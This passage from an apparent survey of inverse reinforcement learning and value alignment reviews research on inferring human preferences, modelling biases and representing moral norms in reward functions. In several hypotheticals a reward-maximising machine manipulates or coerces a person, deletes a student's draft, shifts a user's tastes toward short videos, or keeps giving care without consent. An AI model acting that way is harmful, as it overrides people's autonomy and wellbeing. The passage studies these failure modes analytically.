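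Machine-learning researchers normally judge a model by how well it predicts, but predictive accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Christiano also doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than modelling human behaviour completely. He suspects that any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anybody is looking for.

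He accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people are approximately rational and a simple error model is approximately right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. One difference is that mistakes on a drive are fairly easy to recognise, as when someone misses an exit and turns round. A city's planners may not see the results of a decision for decades, and residents may disagree about whether it was a mistake.

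An incorrect model of human error can also badly distort the inferred reward while still predicting behaviour well. Suppose a learner driver practises reversing into a parking bay on 29 evenings and takes her driving test on the thirtieth day. A model that assumes she enjoys reversing is right on 29 of the 30 days. A model that assumes she wants the licence could be right on all 30, but if it slightly underestimates how much practice she thinks she needs, it will mispredict several evenings and do worse than the first model. An analyst who chooses the more accurate model will then conclude that she enjoys reversing, and a machine acting on that conclusion will keep offering her reversing practice after she has passed.

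### Temptation and false beliefs

One response is to include people's errors in the model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and for preferences that are inconsistent over time. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well without identifying what they value.

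They modelled inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Unlike with the usual discount factor, a person's preferences can reverse as time passes. In their example, Alice is walking to a vegetarian café when she comes to a donut shop and goes in. Suppose k is 1, and the donut shop is three steps away and the café five when she sets out. If the donut is worth D to her and the café C, she compares D/4 with C/6 at the start. When she reaches the donut shop, she compares D with C/3.

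Let C be the café's value to Alice and D the donut's. She set off for the café, so C/6 was greater than D/4, and C is more than 1.5 times D. She then stopped for a donut, so D was greater than C/3, and C is less than 3 times D. Her walk therefore implies that she values the café between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the donut, even though she ate the donut. A model that allows only for random errors would have to treat her route as noise.

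Alice is "naive" in this model because she doesn't foresee the temptation. A "sophisticated" walker with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. But the same detour can have other explanations, such as a walker who wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop on that route was closed. Evans and colleagues therefore infer preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise jointly, and obtain a probability for each combination.

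In one test, the walker chose the donut shop on two trips and took the long way to the café on a third. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model that did not allow for inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so people may be evenly split. Two other experiments support the model more clearly. When 120 participants already had evidence that the walker liked the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. When participants had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, the three most common types matched the model's top three.

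These experiments show that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct, because the walkers' true preferences existed only in the researchers' program. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs some standard other than human judgement. They also had to decide in advance which errors to include, and impatience and false beliefs don't explain why a driver misses an exit because of a quarrel in the back seat.

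### One driver, three explanations

It would be better if an algorithm could work out both the reward and the errors from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that it can't do so without further assumptions.

They divide a person into two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and limitations. If π is the person's policy, then

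π = p(R)

As in Christiano's thought experiment, the observer knows the whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that haven't occurred. The observer also knows how the environment works, and must recover p and R from π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

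Suppose a driver always waits behind a cyclist until there is plenty of room to pass. Let R be 1 for waiting and 0 for squeezing past. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | How the driver chooses | Reward for waiting | Reward for squeezing past | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Wait |
| Perverse, with reward −R | Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Squeeze past |
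| Habit, with no reward | Always waits | 0 | 0 | Either |

A rational driver with reward R and a perverse driver who minimises −R would make the same choices on every road, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. A habit of making those choices predicts the same behaviour, if it covers every situation. Asking the driver doesn't tell these explanations apart, because the answer is also behaviour. A perverse driver who minimises reward in conversation too would give the same answer as a rational one.

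This ambiguity is worse than the kind that Ng and Russell found. An observer can resolve much of theirs by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments, but when the agent's rationality is unknown, more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound from Everitt and colleagues on how much regret this can cause. A policy's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best possible. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

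### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The theory of a perverse driver, who wants to endanger cyclists but always gets it wrong, sounds needlessly complicated. Scientists routinely prefer the simpler of the theories that fit the data, so the obvious response is to reject this one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure something's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything our driver would do is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that explain the driver must together take at least about a million bits, because applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour. The habit explanation needs only the million-bit program and short instructions to ignore the reward and set it to zero, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be.

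The same construction works for a reward that gives 1 for the driver's actual action and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. It also works if the reward is negated and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward instead. Negating both in this way turns any sensible explanation into a perverse one of about the same length, because a program that finds the smallest number is about as short as one that finds the largest.

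Sensible explanations are probably longer than absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a realistic account has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, and that judgements about this vary between cultures and even within the same person. The behaviour doesn't contain this information, so including it makes the explanation longer. They argue for this conclusion but label it a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, a preference for simplicity would rank the sensible explanation no higher than the absurd ones.

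The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but note that there is no settled definition of a reasonable one. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem. Requiring only the reward to be simple doesn't either, because a reward of zero is the simplest possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes the three standard cases, but an analyst could still explain half of the situations by habit and the other half by reward.

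Armstrong and Mindermann also draw a more disturbing consequence for machines that can influence people. Suppose a person's own choices score 6 out of a possible 10 on their true reward, and a machine could change the person's behaviour so that it scored 10. A machine that maximises this reward should make the change, by manipulation or coercion if necessary. They note that their formalism doesn't capture ideas such as self-determination. A defender of Russell's proposal can reply that people value running their own lives, so a correct reward would count the loss. But then whether the machine refrains depends on whether it has inferred that part of the reward correctly.

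The theorem has little effect on IRL from driving data, because those studies assume that drivers are approximately rational, which rules out both the perverse driver and the driver who wants nothing. That assumption doesn't settle the less extreme but more serious cases, such as whether the late-braking driver enjoys hard braking or is inattentive.

### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with a neural network while making only a few assumptions. They illustrate the danger of a wrong assumption with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If the analyst assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, the analyst may conclude that the student enjoys the late nights. A machine might then delete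 the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Their first assumption is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They note that this doesn't rule out the perverse explanation, so they need a second assumption, which has two versions. In one, the analyst already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and uses these to learn how the person plans. In the other, they assume the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts both the planner and the rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

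Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated demonstrators in small mazes. Six demonstrators always took the action that seemed best to them. One of these was optimal, and the others were impatient in the naive or the sophisticated way, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Another six had the same tendencies but also made random errors. The score is the reward that a machine could earn by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging the published results within each group gives this comparison:

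| Method | Without random errors | With random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learns planner, assumes near-optimality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

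Learning the planner was the most robust approach, but the results disappointed Shah and colleagues. They judged that the networks planned only approximately, and that this lost more than learning gained. The table supports that judgement for demonstrators without random errors, where the exact planner did much better. Over all twelve demonstrators, however, both learning methods beat the exact planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need a compromise between learning everything and using what is already known about human biases.

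Another of their results is good evidence for Christiano's argument. When they left out the initial training on optimal behaviour, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, so this version had learned almost nothing useful about the reward. Yet it predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new mazes correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training.

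### Errors that reveal more

Human error can be an obstacle, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that it can also make behaviour more informative, provided the analyst models it correctly.

In their merging example, a driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed, so an observer can't infer that preference from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by going off the road if he cares enough about speed, and otherwise merges normally. An observer who knows that he is short-sighted can therefore learn something about how much he values speed.

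The simulation had four possible rewards. Chan and colleagues measured the observer's error by log loss, which is zero if the observer is certain of the right reward and about 1.386 if it considers all four equally likely. After watching the driver with the longest planning horizon, the observer had a log loss of 1.383, so it had learned almost nothing. With the shortest horizon, the loss fell to 0.690, about the same as narrowing the four rewards to two.

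They found similar effects in small random MDPs. They altered a rational planner in eight ways, such as making it optimistic, impatient or prone to random errors. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality allowed better inference than perfect rationality did. They also proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour. A perfectly rational version of the ramp driver from the introduction would have taken both kinds of gap every time, hiding how much better one was than the other.

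But the benefit depends on using the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased planners as Boltzmann-rational, the inferences were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a bigger one is too far away to notice. An observer using the Boltzmann model would treat this as evidence that the distant reward isn't much bigger. The model didn't have to be exact, though. Inferences were often still better than under the Boltzmann assumption when the observer assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or used the wrong model of short-sightedness for a short-sighted person.

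This is encouraging for researchers who can identify the main biases in a domain. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the experimenters in these tests told the observer which type of bias to account for. Chan and colleagues say they used simulated people partly because nobody can observe a real person's reward function. To check an inference about a real person, the experimenters would need their own way to find out what that person wants, and that method could contain the same mistake. In the following years, researchers proved general theorems about how much damage a slightly wrong behavioural model can do.

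### Putting the assumptions in the open

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they include judgements about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They conclude that researchers should look for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let them infer the rest from data.

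Shah and colleagues tested two early examples of normative assumptions, that people are close to optimal and that we know what someone wants in a particular task. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest also using evidence about how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Two exactly opposite rewards could explain her call. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better.

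If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check the code to see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human Alice, the observer would have to do something similar with her brain. Even with the program, the observer would have to assume that a variable labelled as an estimate of the cards really is one.

Stating assumptions openly lets other people challenge them, but it doesn't make them neutral. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Slovic and Tversky gave participants a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. The participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Few people will object if an engineer assumes that drivers don't want to crash, but an engineer who assumes that smokers would rather quit, or that people who work every weekend would rather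 be at home, is taking a position on how other people should live.

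## 2017–2026: whether moral norms and values fit in a reward function

Even a perfect model of human error would help only if a reward function can represent what people care about. Critics doubt this most for morality. Moral rules often depend on what happened earlier, or forbid an act no matter how much someone would gain from it, and a sum of rewards for states and acts represents both kinds of rule poorly.

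In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue against a suggestion by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark that machines could learn ethical behaviour through IRL. They agree that nobody can write all of morality into a machine by hand, but they claim that IRL by itself won't supply it either.

### A shop where theft pays

Their first example is a shop with a trinket on the shelf. The shopper has 50 dollars, the trinket costs 30, and it is worth 60 to the shopper. Staying in the shop costs 0.1 per time step, which is small enough to ignore. Getting caught stealing costs 100. If p is the chance of getting caught, the two options are worth

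buying: 60 − 30 = 30

stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing therefore has a higher expected reward than buying whenever p is below 0.3. With p at 0.1, the expected reward is 50 for stealing and 30 for buying. An ordinary reinforcement learner will learn to steal under these conditions, and an IRL system that learns from its behavior will learn to shoplift too. Arnold and colleagues note that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem. They think IRL makes it harder to fix, because the system contains no explicit rule about theft that someone could correct by talking to the system.

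Recording only people who pay is of limited help. If p is 0.5, stealing is worth only 10, so someone willing to steal buys the trinket too and looks just like an honest shopper. If p is 0.1, a shopper who pays gives up 20, and an observer can represent her honesty as an amount subtracted from the value of stealing. But her purchase shows only that this amount is at least 20. Suppose the observer settles on 25 and the shop raises the price to 48. Buying is now worth 12 and stealing 60 − 10 − 25 = 25, so the model predicts that she will steal, although most people who think theft is wrong don't change their minds when prices go up.

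The observer could instead choose an enormous penalty, say a million. Then a one in ten thousand chance of walking out with an unpaid item by mistake carries an expected penalty of 100, which is more than the trinket is worth, so a machine with this reward would never go shopping. Gabriel describes a more general difficulty, which is that many moral theories treat rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a good result. He thinks it may be hard to guarantee that a machine built to maximise something will respect such limits, whereas utilitarianism, which is itself about maximising, suits reinforcement learning well.

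### A rule that depends on the past

The second example from Arnold and colleagues has three states and two abstract rules. The states could be a pharmacy, a ward and the hall between them, with a hospital robot travelling back and forth. When the robot enters the hall from the pharmacy, it must go on to the ward, and when it enters from the ward, it must go on to the pharmacy. The state records only the robot's current location.

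IRL looks for a reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state. A standard theorem guarantees that every such reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Such a policy always turns the same way in the hall, so no reward on these three states can make the correct route better than every wrong one, even with unlimited demonstrations.

Arnold and colleagues say that fixed and random policies both fail half the time. This is correct for a robot that turns either way with equal probability each time it reaches the hall. A robot that always turns towards the ward fails more often there, because after its first trip it always arrives from the ward and goes straight back.

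Giving the robot a memory fixes this. The hall becomes two states, "in the hall, coming from the pharmacy" and "in the hall, coming from the ward", and a reward of 1 for each correct turn is then enough. Arnold and colleagues call this moral splitting. They object that somebody has to know which facts about the past to add, and IRL doesn't provide them.

Memory also increases the number of states. Each yes-or-no fact about the past doubles it, so 20 norms with one such fact each turn the robot's three locations into more than three million states (3 × 2²⁰). Many norms need more than one bit, since a promise has a content, a recipient and perhaps a deadline. In the extreme case, the state contains the robot's whole history, so the robot never visits the same state twice and a demonstration in one state teaches it nothing about any other. An analyst can avoid this by treating morally similar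 states as one, but a person must again decide which states are morally similar, because IRL does not determine this.

Arnold and colleagues also point out that a learner can't choose what it observes, and that norms exist partly so that nobody has to try the forbidden acts. A machine shouldn't need to see a stabbing to learn that stabbing is wrong. IRL can learn something from the absence of an act. If diners have held knives millions of times and never stabbed a waiter, the Boltzmann model assigns stabbing a very low reward. But diners also never eat soup with a fork, and a learner can't tell from the records that one act is wrong and the other merely useless. The difference matters if the restaurant runs out of spoons, because using a fork might then be reasonable, while stabbing a waiter would still be wrong.

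### What a reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the question in general. They imagined a designer, Alice, who knows exactly what she wants an agent to do and looks for a reward function that conveys it. Alice may specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that for each type of specification, some environments have tasks that no reward function on the given states can express. This holds even if Alice can also choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

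One of their examples requires an agent to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. A family version is a parent with two children, Ann and Ben, who both want the front seat on Saturday and on Sunday. The parent doesn't mind who goes first as long as each child gets a turn. Let x be the reward for Saturday's choice and y the reward for Sunday's, with any discount already included. The four policies are worth

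fair: x(Ann) + y(Ben) and x(Ben) + y(Ann)

unfair: x(Ann) + y(Ann) and x(Ben) + y(Ben)

Both lines add up to the same total, so no choice of numbers can make both fair policies worth more than both unfair ones. Over many fair weekends, each child would sit in front half the time on each day. An IRL system could infer from this that the parent doesn't care who sits there, and that giving Ann both days is fine.

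Another of their tasks is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is, on a grid. A step north from the same square is right if the agent has been going north and wrong if it has been going east. In a third example, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they earn the same total and no reward can rank one above the other. People do distinguish between such cases. We think differently of a treasurer who would have embezzled if the auditor had been away, even if the auditor was always there. Arnold and colleagues include counterfactuals, along with intentions, reasons and norms, among the things we consider when we judge an act.

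Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any finite environment and any task of these three types, finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each one with the policies that differ from it by a single action, and uses linear programming to look for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the others.

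They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and that share rose as the policies within a set became more different from one another. Random sets of policies aren't moral norms, so these results don't show how many norms a reward can express. But norms that people can satisfy in several different ways, such as taking turns, resemble the sets that more often had no suitable reward.

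They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward works in all of them. This result is more troubling for IRL, because the main argument for inferring a reward instead of copying behaviour was that the reward would transfer to new environments.

Adding information to the state resolves some of the examples. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites a simple procedure for constructing states that resolves one of the counterexamples. For the weekend drive, Sunday's state only needs to include who sat in front on Saturday. Another option is to use several rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a reward with several dimensions can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. The parent could count Ann's turns and Ben's turns separately and require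 one of each. That requirement expresses the moral norm, and the parent is no longer just maximising one number.

The analyst could also assign a number to each whole history instead of adding up rewards for single steps. This can express any of these rules, but it makes inference much harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A preference for apples fits these purchases, but so does a function that assigns 1 to exactly this history and 0 to every other. The second explanation is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, and it is useless for predicting the next purchase. They conclude that any representation of preferences has to trade off what it can express against how easy it is to learn and use.

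### Inferring rules instead of rewards

Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which explicit norms limit what the machine may do and a reward chooses among the remaining options. In their grid example, a machine can reach either of two goals. Even if the nearer goal has the higher reward, a norm forbids it, so the machine learns to reach the other. In the shop example, the machine would rule out leaving without paying before comparing prices, so theft would no longer need a numerical penalty.

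Behaviour can provide evidence for such limits. Suppose an observer knows that stealing the trinket is worth 50 and buying it is worth 30. If the shopper always pays, something other than money must rule out theft. The observer can draw this conclusion only if they know the rest of the reward, since the shopper may otherwise be more afraid of getting caught than the observer assumed.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a way to infer whole norms. It expresses them in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The hospital robot's first norm becomes "always, if you are at the pharmacy, then be in the hall next and on the ward after that".

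Their program searches for short rules that the demonstrators follow much better than random behaviour would. A rule that random behaviour always satisfies too, such as never being in two places at once, therefore scores nothing. The program measures a violation by the fewest time steps it would have to delete from the record for the rest to comply, and it gives later steps less weight. It also turns each candidate rule into a small automaton that stores only the facts about the past needed to apply the rule, which does the moral splitting automatically, one rule at a time.

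To show that IRL needs something like this, Kasenberg and colleagues simulated a robot that cares for a patient. At each step, the patient has a 0.1 probability of giving consent and a 0.1 probability of withdrawing it, and the robot should provide care only if the patient's latest signal was consent. The state includes any signal given at that step and whether the robot provided care on the previous step, but not whether the patient currently consents. In each of 500 trials, a standard IRL algorithm received 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In every trial, the policy it learned did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

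This result doesn't quite support Kasenberg and colleagues' explanation that no reward on these states could produce the right behaviour. The state includes the robot's previous action, so a robot that has behaved correctly so far can continue to do so by repeating that action unless the patient signals otherwise. A reward on both states and actions could encourage this. Kasenberg and colleagues gave a weight to each of the six states and none to actions. Since the robot's action affects only whether the next state records care, such a reward favours either always giving care or never giving it, and both are wrong about half the time.

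The workaround would work poorly in a real hospital, because a robot that once provided care without consent would treat its own mistake as permission to continue. The comparison is also incomplete, because the demonstrations came from a program that already had the consent rule. Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference could find this rule in principle but would take a long time.

They also discuss the obvious reply, adding the patient's wish to the state. That works for this one norm, but they argue that, in general, an engineer who knows which part of the past an unknown norm depends on practically knows the norm already. They allow that other methods could learn the memory and the reward together, perhaps with a recurrent neural network, though people would find such a network harder to inspect. They also concede that norm inference needs a list of relevant facts, such as what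 counts as a signal of consent, much as IRL needs features.

In the opposite test, demonstrators followed random rewards on a 4 by 4 grid and obeyed no norm. In many of the 50 trials, a machine that obeyed the inferred rules still earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. This suggests that searching for rules does little harm when there are none to find, at least on a small grid. But a rule that fits behaviour isn't necessarily moral. If a thief never pays when nobody is looking, the search would favour that rule because it is short and he follows it consistently.

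Rules also apply in some circumstances and not in others. A household robot should respect someone's privacy before entering a bathroom, but needn't worry about it before entering a kitchen. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, keep rewards but give each norm its own. A second function, also learned from demonstrations, estimates how strongly each norm applies in the present state and context:

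R = Σ a_k(s, c)·R_k(s)

Here R_k is the reward for norm k, R₀ is the reward for the task itself, and the activations a_k are never negative and add up to 1. In a variant, the machine uses only the reward with the highest activation.

Guo and colleagues use the example of a robot waiter crossing a 15 by 15 room to the kitchen during a party. It should serve guests who want something and avoid disturbing the others. With ten guests who each either want service or don't, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts. Including the context in the state would give 225 × 1,024, or about 230,000 states. Guo and colleagues instead solve one 225-state problem for each norm, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of norms. They report that their method succeeds in the party example.

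The saving depends on the assumption that the robot's actions don't affect the context. That is reasonable for the weather or a guest's thirst, but it fails for promises, apologies and debts, where the robot's own earlier act creates the obligation. The weighted version also lets norms trade off against each other and against the task, so it has the same trouble as the shop with acts that nobody should do, whatever the benefit.

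### What people do, and which people

Even if one of these methods could represent every norm that people follow, Gabriel's argument from the introduction would still apply, because people may follow bad norms. He applies it to several ways of avoiding the choice of moral principles. A machine could learn from a moral expert, infer values from large numbers of people, or take part in a simulated society in which designers keep the agents that behave best. Gabriel says someone still has to decide who the expert is, whose data to include, or what counts as behaving best. An algorithm that treats every record as evidence will learn from people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable unless someone excludes their data.

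Counting everyone equally isn't neutral either, because people have preferences about how others live. Suppose ten neighbours each mildly dislike a man's choice of partner, which lowers each neighbour's reward by 1, while the relationship raises his by 8. A machine that maximised the sum of perfectly inferred rewards would try to end the relationship. Gabriel notes that some preferences are also malicious, since people sometimes want to see others fail. Inferring each person's interests correctly wouldn't be enough either, because stealing may be in someone's interest, and scapegoating an innocent person may be in the interest of a whole society.

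A defender of IRL can answer part of this by pointing out that parents and schools also have to decide whom children should learn from, yet children can still learn morality from examples. IRL can estimate what people want once someone else has decided whose wants count and within what limits. Gabriel's own view allows for this, since he suggests principles with a nested structure, such as Mill's principle that people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else. A machine could use IRL to learn what a person wishes within that limit.

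Gabriel thinks the central task is to find a fair process for choosing the boundary, since people hold different but reasonable beliefs about value. This makes IRL one part of a larger system. Its more ambitious supporters hoped it would do more, but this role may be enough for a household robot.

### Values that no single scale ranks

A different objection applies even to one person with admirable values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that two options can be good or bad in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. They call this a preferential gap. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom.

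A reward function cannot leave two options unranked, because it gives each a number, and of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. Suppose someone repeatedly faces choices of this kind and picks each option half the time. The log-odds are zero, so the logit model assigns the two options equal rewards. Now add a small cash bonus for moving, large enough to decide her choice between two otherwise identical moves. The model predicts that she will now move more than half the time. If she still picks each option equally often, the model can fit her behavior only if the bonus has value when the moves are otherwise identical and none when she chooses between the two countries. An analyst could keep the model by assuming that her choices between the countries are completely random, but that would mean assuming she takes the least care over the hardest decision of her life.

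Some theorists would reply that she is being irrational, because a trader could exploit her. Let A be her present situation, A− the same situation with slightly less money, and B the move abroad. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so she may agree to swap A for B and then B for A−. She would then have A−, which is worse than A. Such arguments, known as money pumps, are a standard reason for thinking that rational agents must rank everything on one scale.

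Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and by Petersen that answers the argument with a rule for choosing. If she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down, she will refuse A− because she gave up A, so she loses nothing and keeps her gap. The rule complicates IRL because whether she accepts A− then depends on what she had before. As with the robot in the hall, a reward on the options in front of her can't reproduce her choices.

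Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as freedom, safety or honesty, then weighs the concepts against each other as far as the situation allows, which may leave some options unranked, and finally acts. Inferring values would mean working backwards from the action through all three stages. They doubt that decisions alone contain enough information for this, and suggest that language models could help because these models have learned from human text how people use words like "helpful" or "honest".

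The strongest argument for a single scale is practical. Someone deciding whether to move must either move or stay, and a machine acting for her can't do both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off, as the ramp driver readily does in giving up a metre for a second. They worry that a machine using the same method for choices between careers or forms of government might steer people towards an option because a model ranked it first, even though the people themselves had not.

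### Preferences that change

IRL normally assumes that the demonstrator's reward function stays fixed. But people change, and a machine that spends years with someone may help cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the MDP to allow for this by replacing the single reward with a family of rewards R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change θ, and the same person may judge the same event differently under different values of θ.

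Suppose a woman gets 3 units of reward from an evening with a book and 1 from an evening of short videos. After a few weeks of well-chosen videos, she would get 5 from the videos and 1 from a book. A machine that maximises whatever reward she has at the time does better by changing her tastes, since 5 is more than 3. If it maximised her original reward instead, it would leave her tastes alone, because an evening of videos would still count for only 1.

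The second machine seems better because it protects her from the videos, but it also keeps her away from the opera. She would be bored there at first and might come to love it. If the opera is worth 1 to her now and 5 later, while books fall from 3 to 1, the numbers are the same as they were for the videos. Most people would call the change caused by the videos manipulation and the change caused by the opera education, but the two reward functions don't contain that distinction.

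Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural definitions of what it means for a machine to be aligned with a person whose preferences can change. They show that each definition may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing alignment techniques can give a system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways.

One could ask the woman which changes she would welcome. This is probably the most promising reply, since people do have views about how they want to develop. Some smokers, for example, want to quit. But a machine that can change her taste in entertainment may also be able to change her views about which tastes are worth having. This matters little for a car that learns a driver's preferred acceleration, but an assistant that chooses what someone reads every day partly shapes the reward it is meant to infer.

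### Inferring values from other values

People also have many preferences that they never get the chance to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had occasion to run away from one, so an observer of his behaviour would have no direct evidence of this preference. He calls the general difficulty the value generalisation problem. A person's behaviour can show how they value some outcomes, but a machine has to predict how they value the rest.

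He treats a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge it if it happened. Even a perfect interpretation of everything a person does would leave out their judgments of new technologies, unfamiliar disasters and most of ordinary life.

Statistics can fill some of the gaps. A music service can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard, because many similar listeners have heard it. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work when a preference depends on someone's personal circumstances, and it can't work for events without precedent. The problem also grows with a machine's abilities, because a system that could affect the whole world would need far more information about people's preferences than one that only picks songs, including how people value outcomes that no one has seen.

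His solution starts from how easily people make such predictions. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health. On this view, human values seem chaotic but have a structure, because people value many things for the sake of other things.

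In his main example, Miriam gets a flu shot. She values being vaccinated only because she values not having the flu and believes the vaccine will help. An observer who knows that she wants to avoid the flu and trusts the vaccine can predict that she will value the shot and probably get one. Reasoning in the other direction, an observer who sees her get the shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu.

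De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 40% to 10%. With the vaccine, her expected loss is 1, and without it 4, so being vaccinated is worth 3 to her. If she thought she was already immune, her risk would be the same either way and the vaccine would be worth nothing.

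An IRL system that sees Miriam get the flu shot might instead conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding. According to de Font-Reaulx, this conclusion mistakes a means for an end, as with the learner driver who seemed to enjoy reversing, and leaves the system unable to infer that Miriam wants to avoid the flu. A machine acting on this reward would have no reason to warn her that her dinner guest is ill. He blames the representation of values by a utility function, which records how much someone values an outcome but not why.

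The criticism fits some uses of IRL better than others. Since Ng and Russell, IRL has distinguished the reward for being in a state from the long-run value of reaching it. An analyst who includes the flu in the states, with accurate risks of catching it, can put the reward on staying healthy and treat the shot as a means. One shot doesn't show whether Miriam values the shot itself or staying healthy, but her behaviour when she is already immune would help. De Font-Reaulx grants that reinforcement learning with a model of the world has the basic tools for this. His proposal also uses Miriam's beliefs about the vaccine, whereas classical IRL uses the true probabilities, and it extends the inference to outcomes she has never faced.

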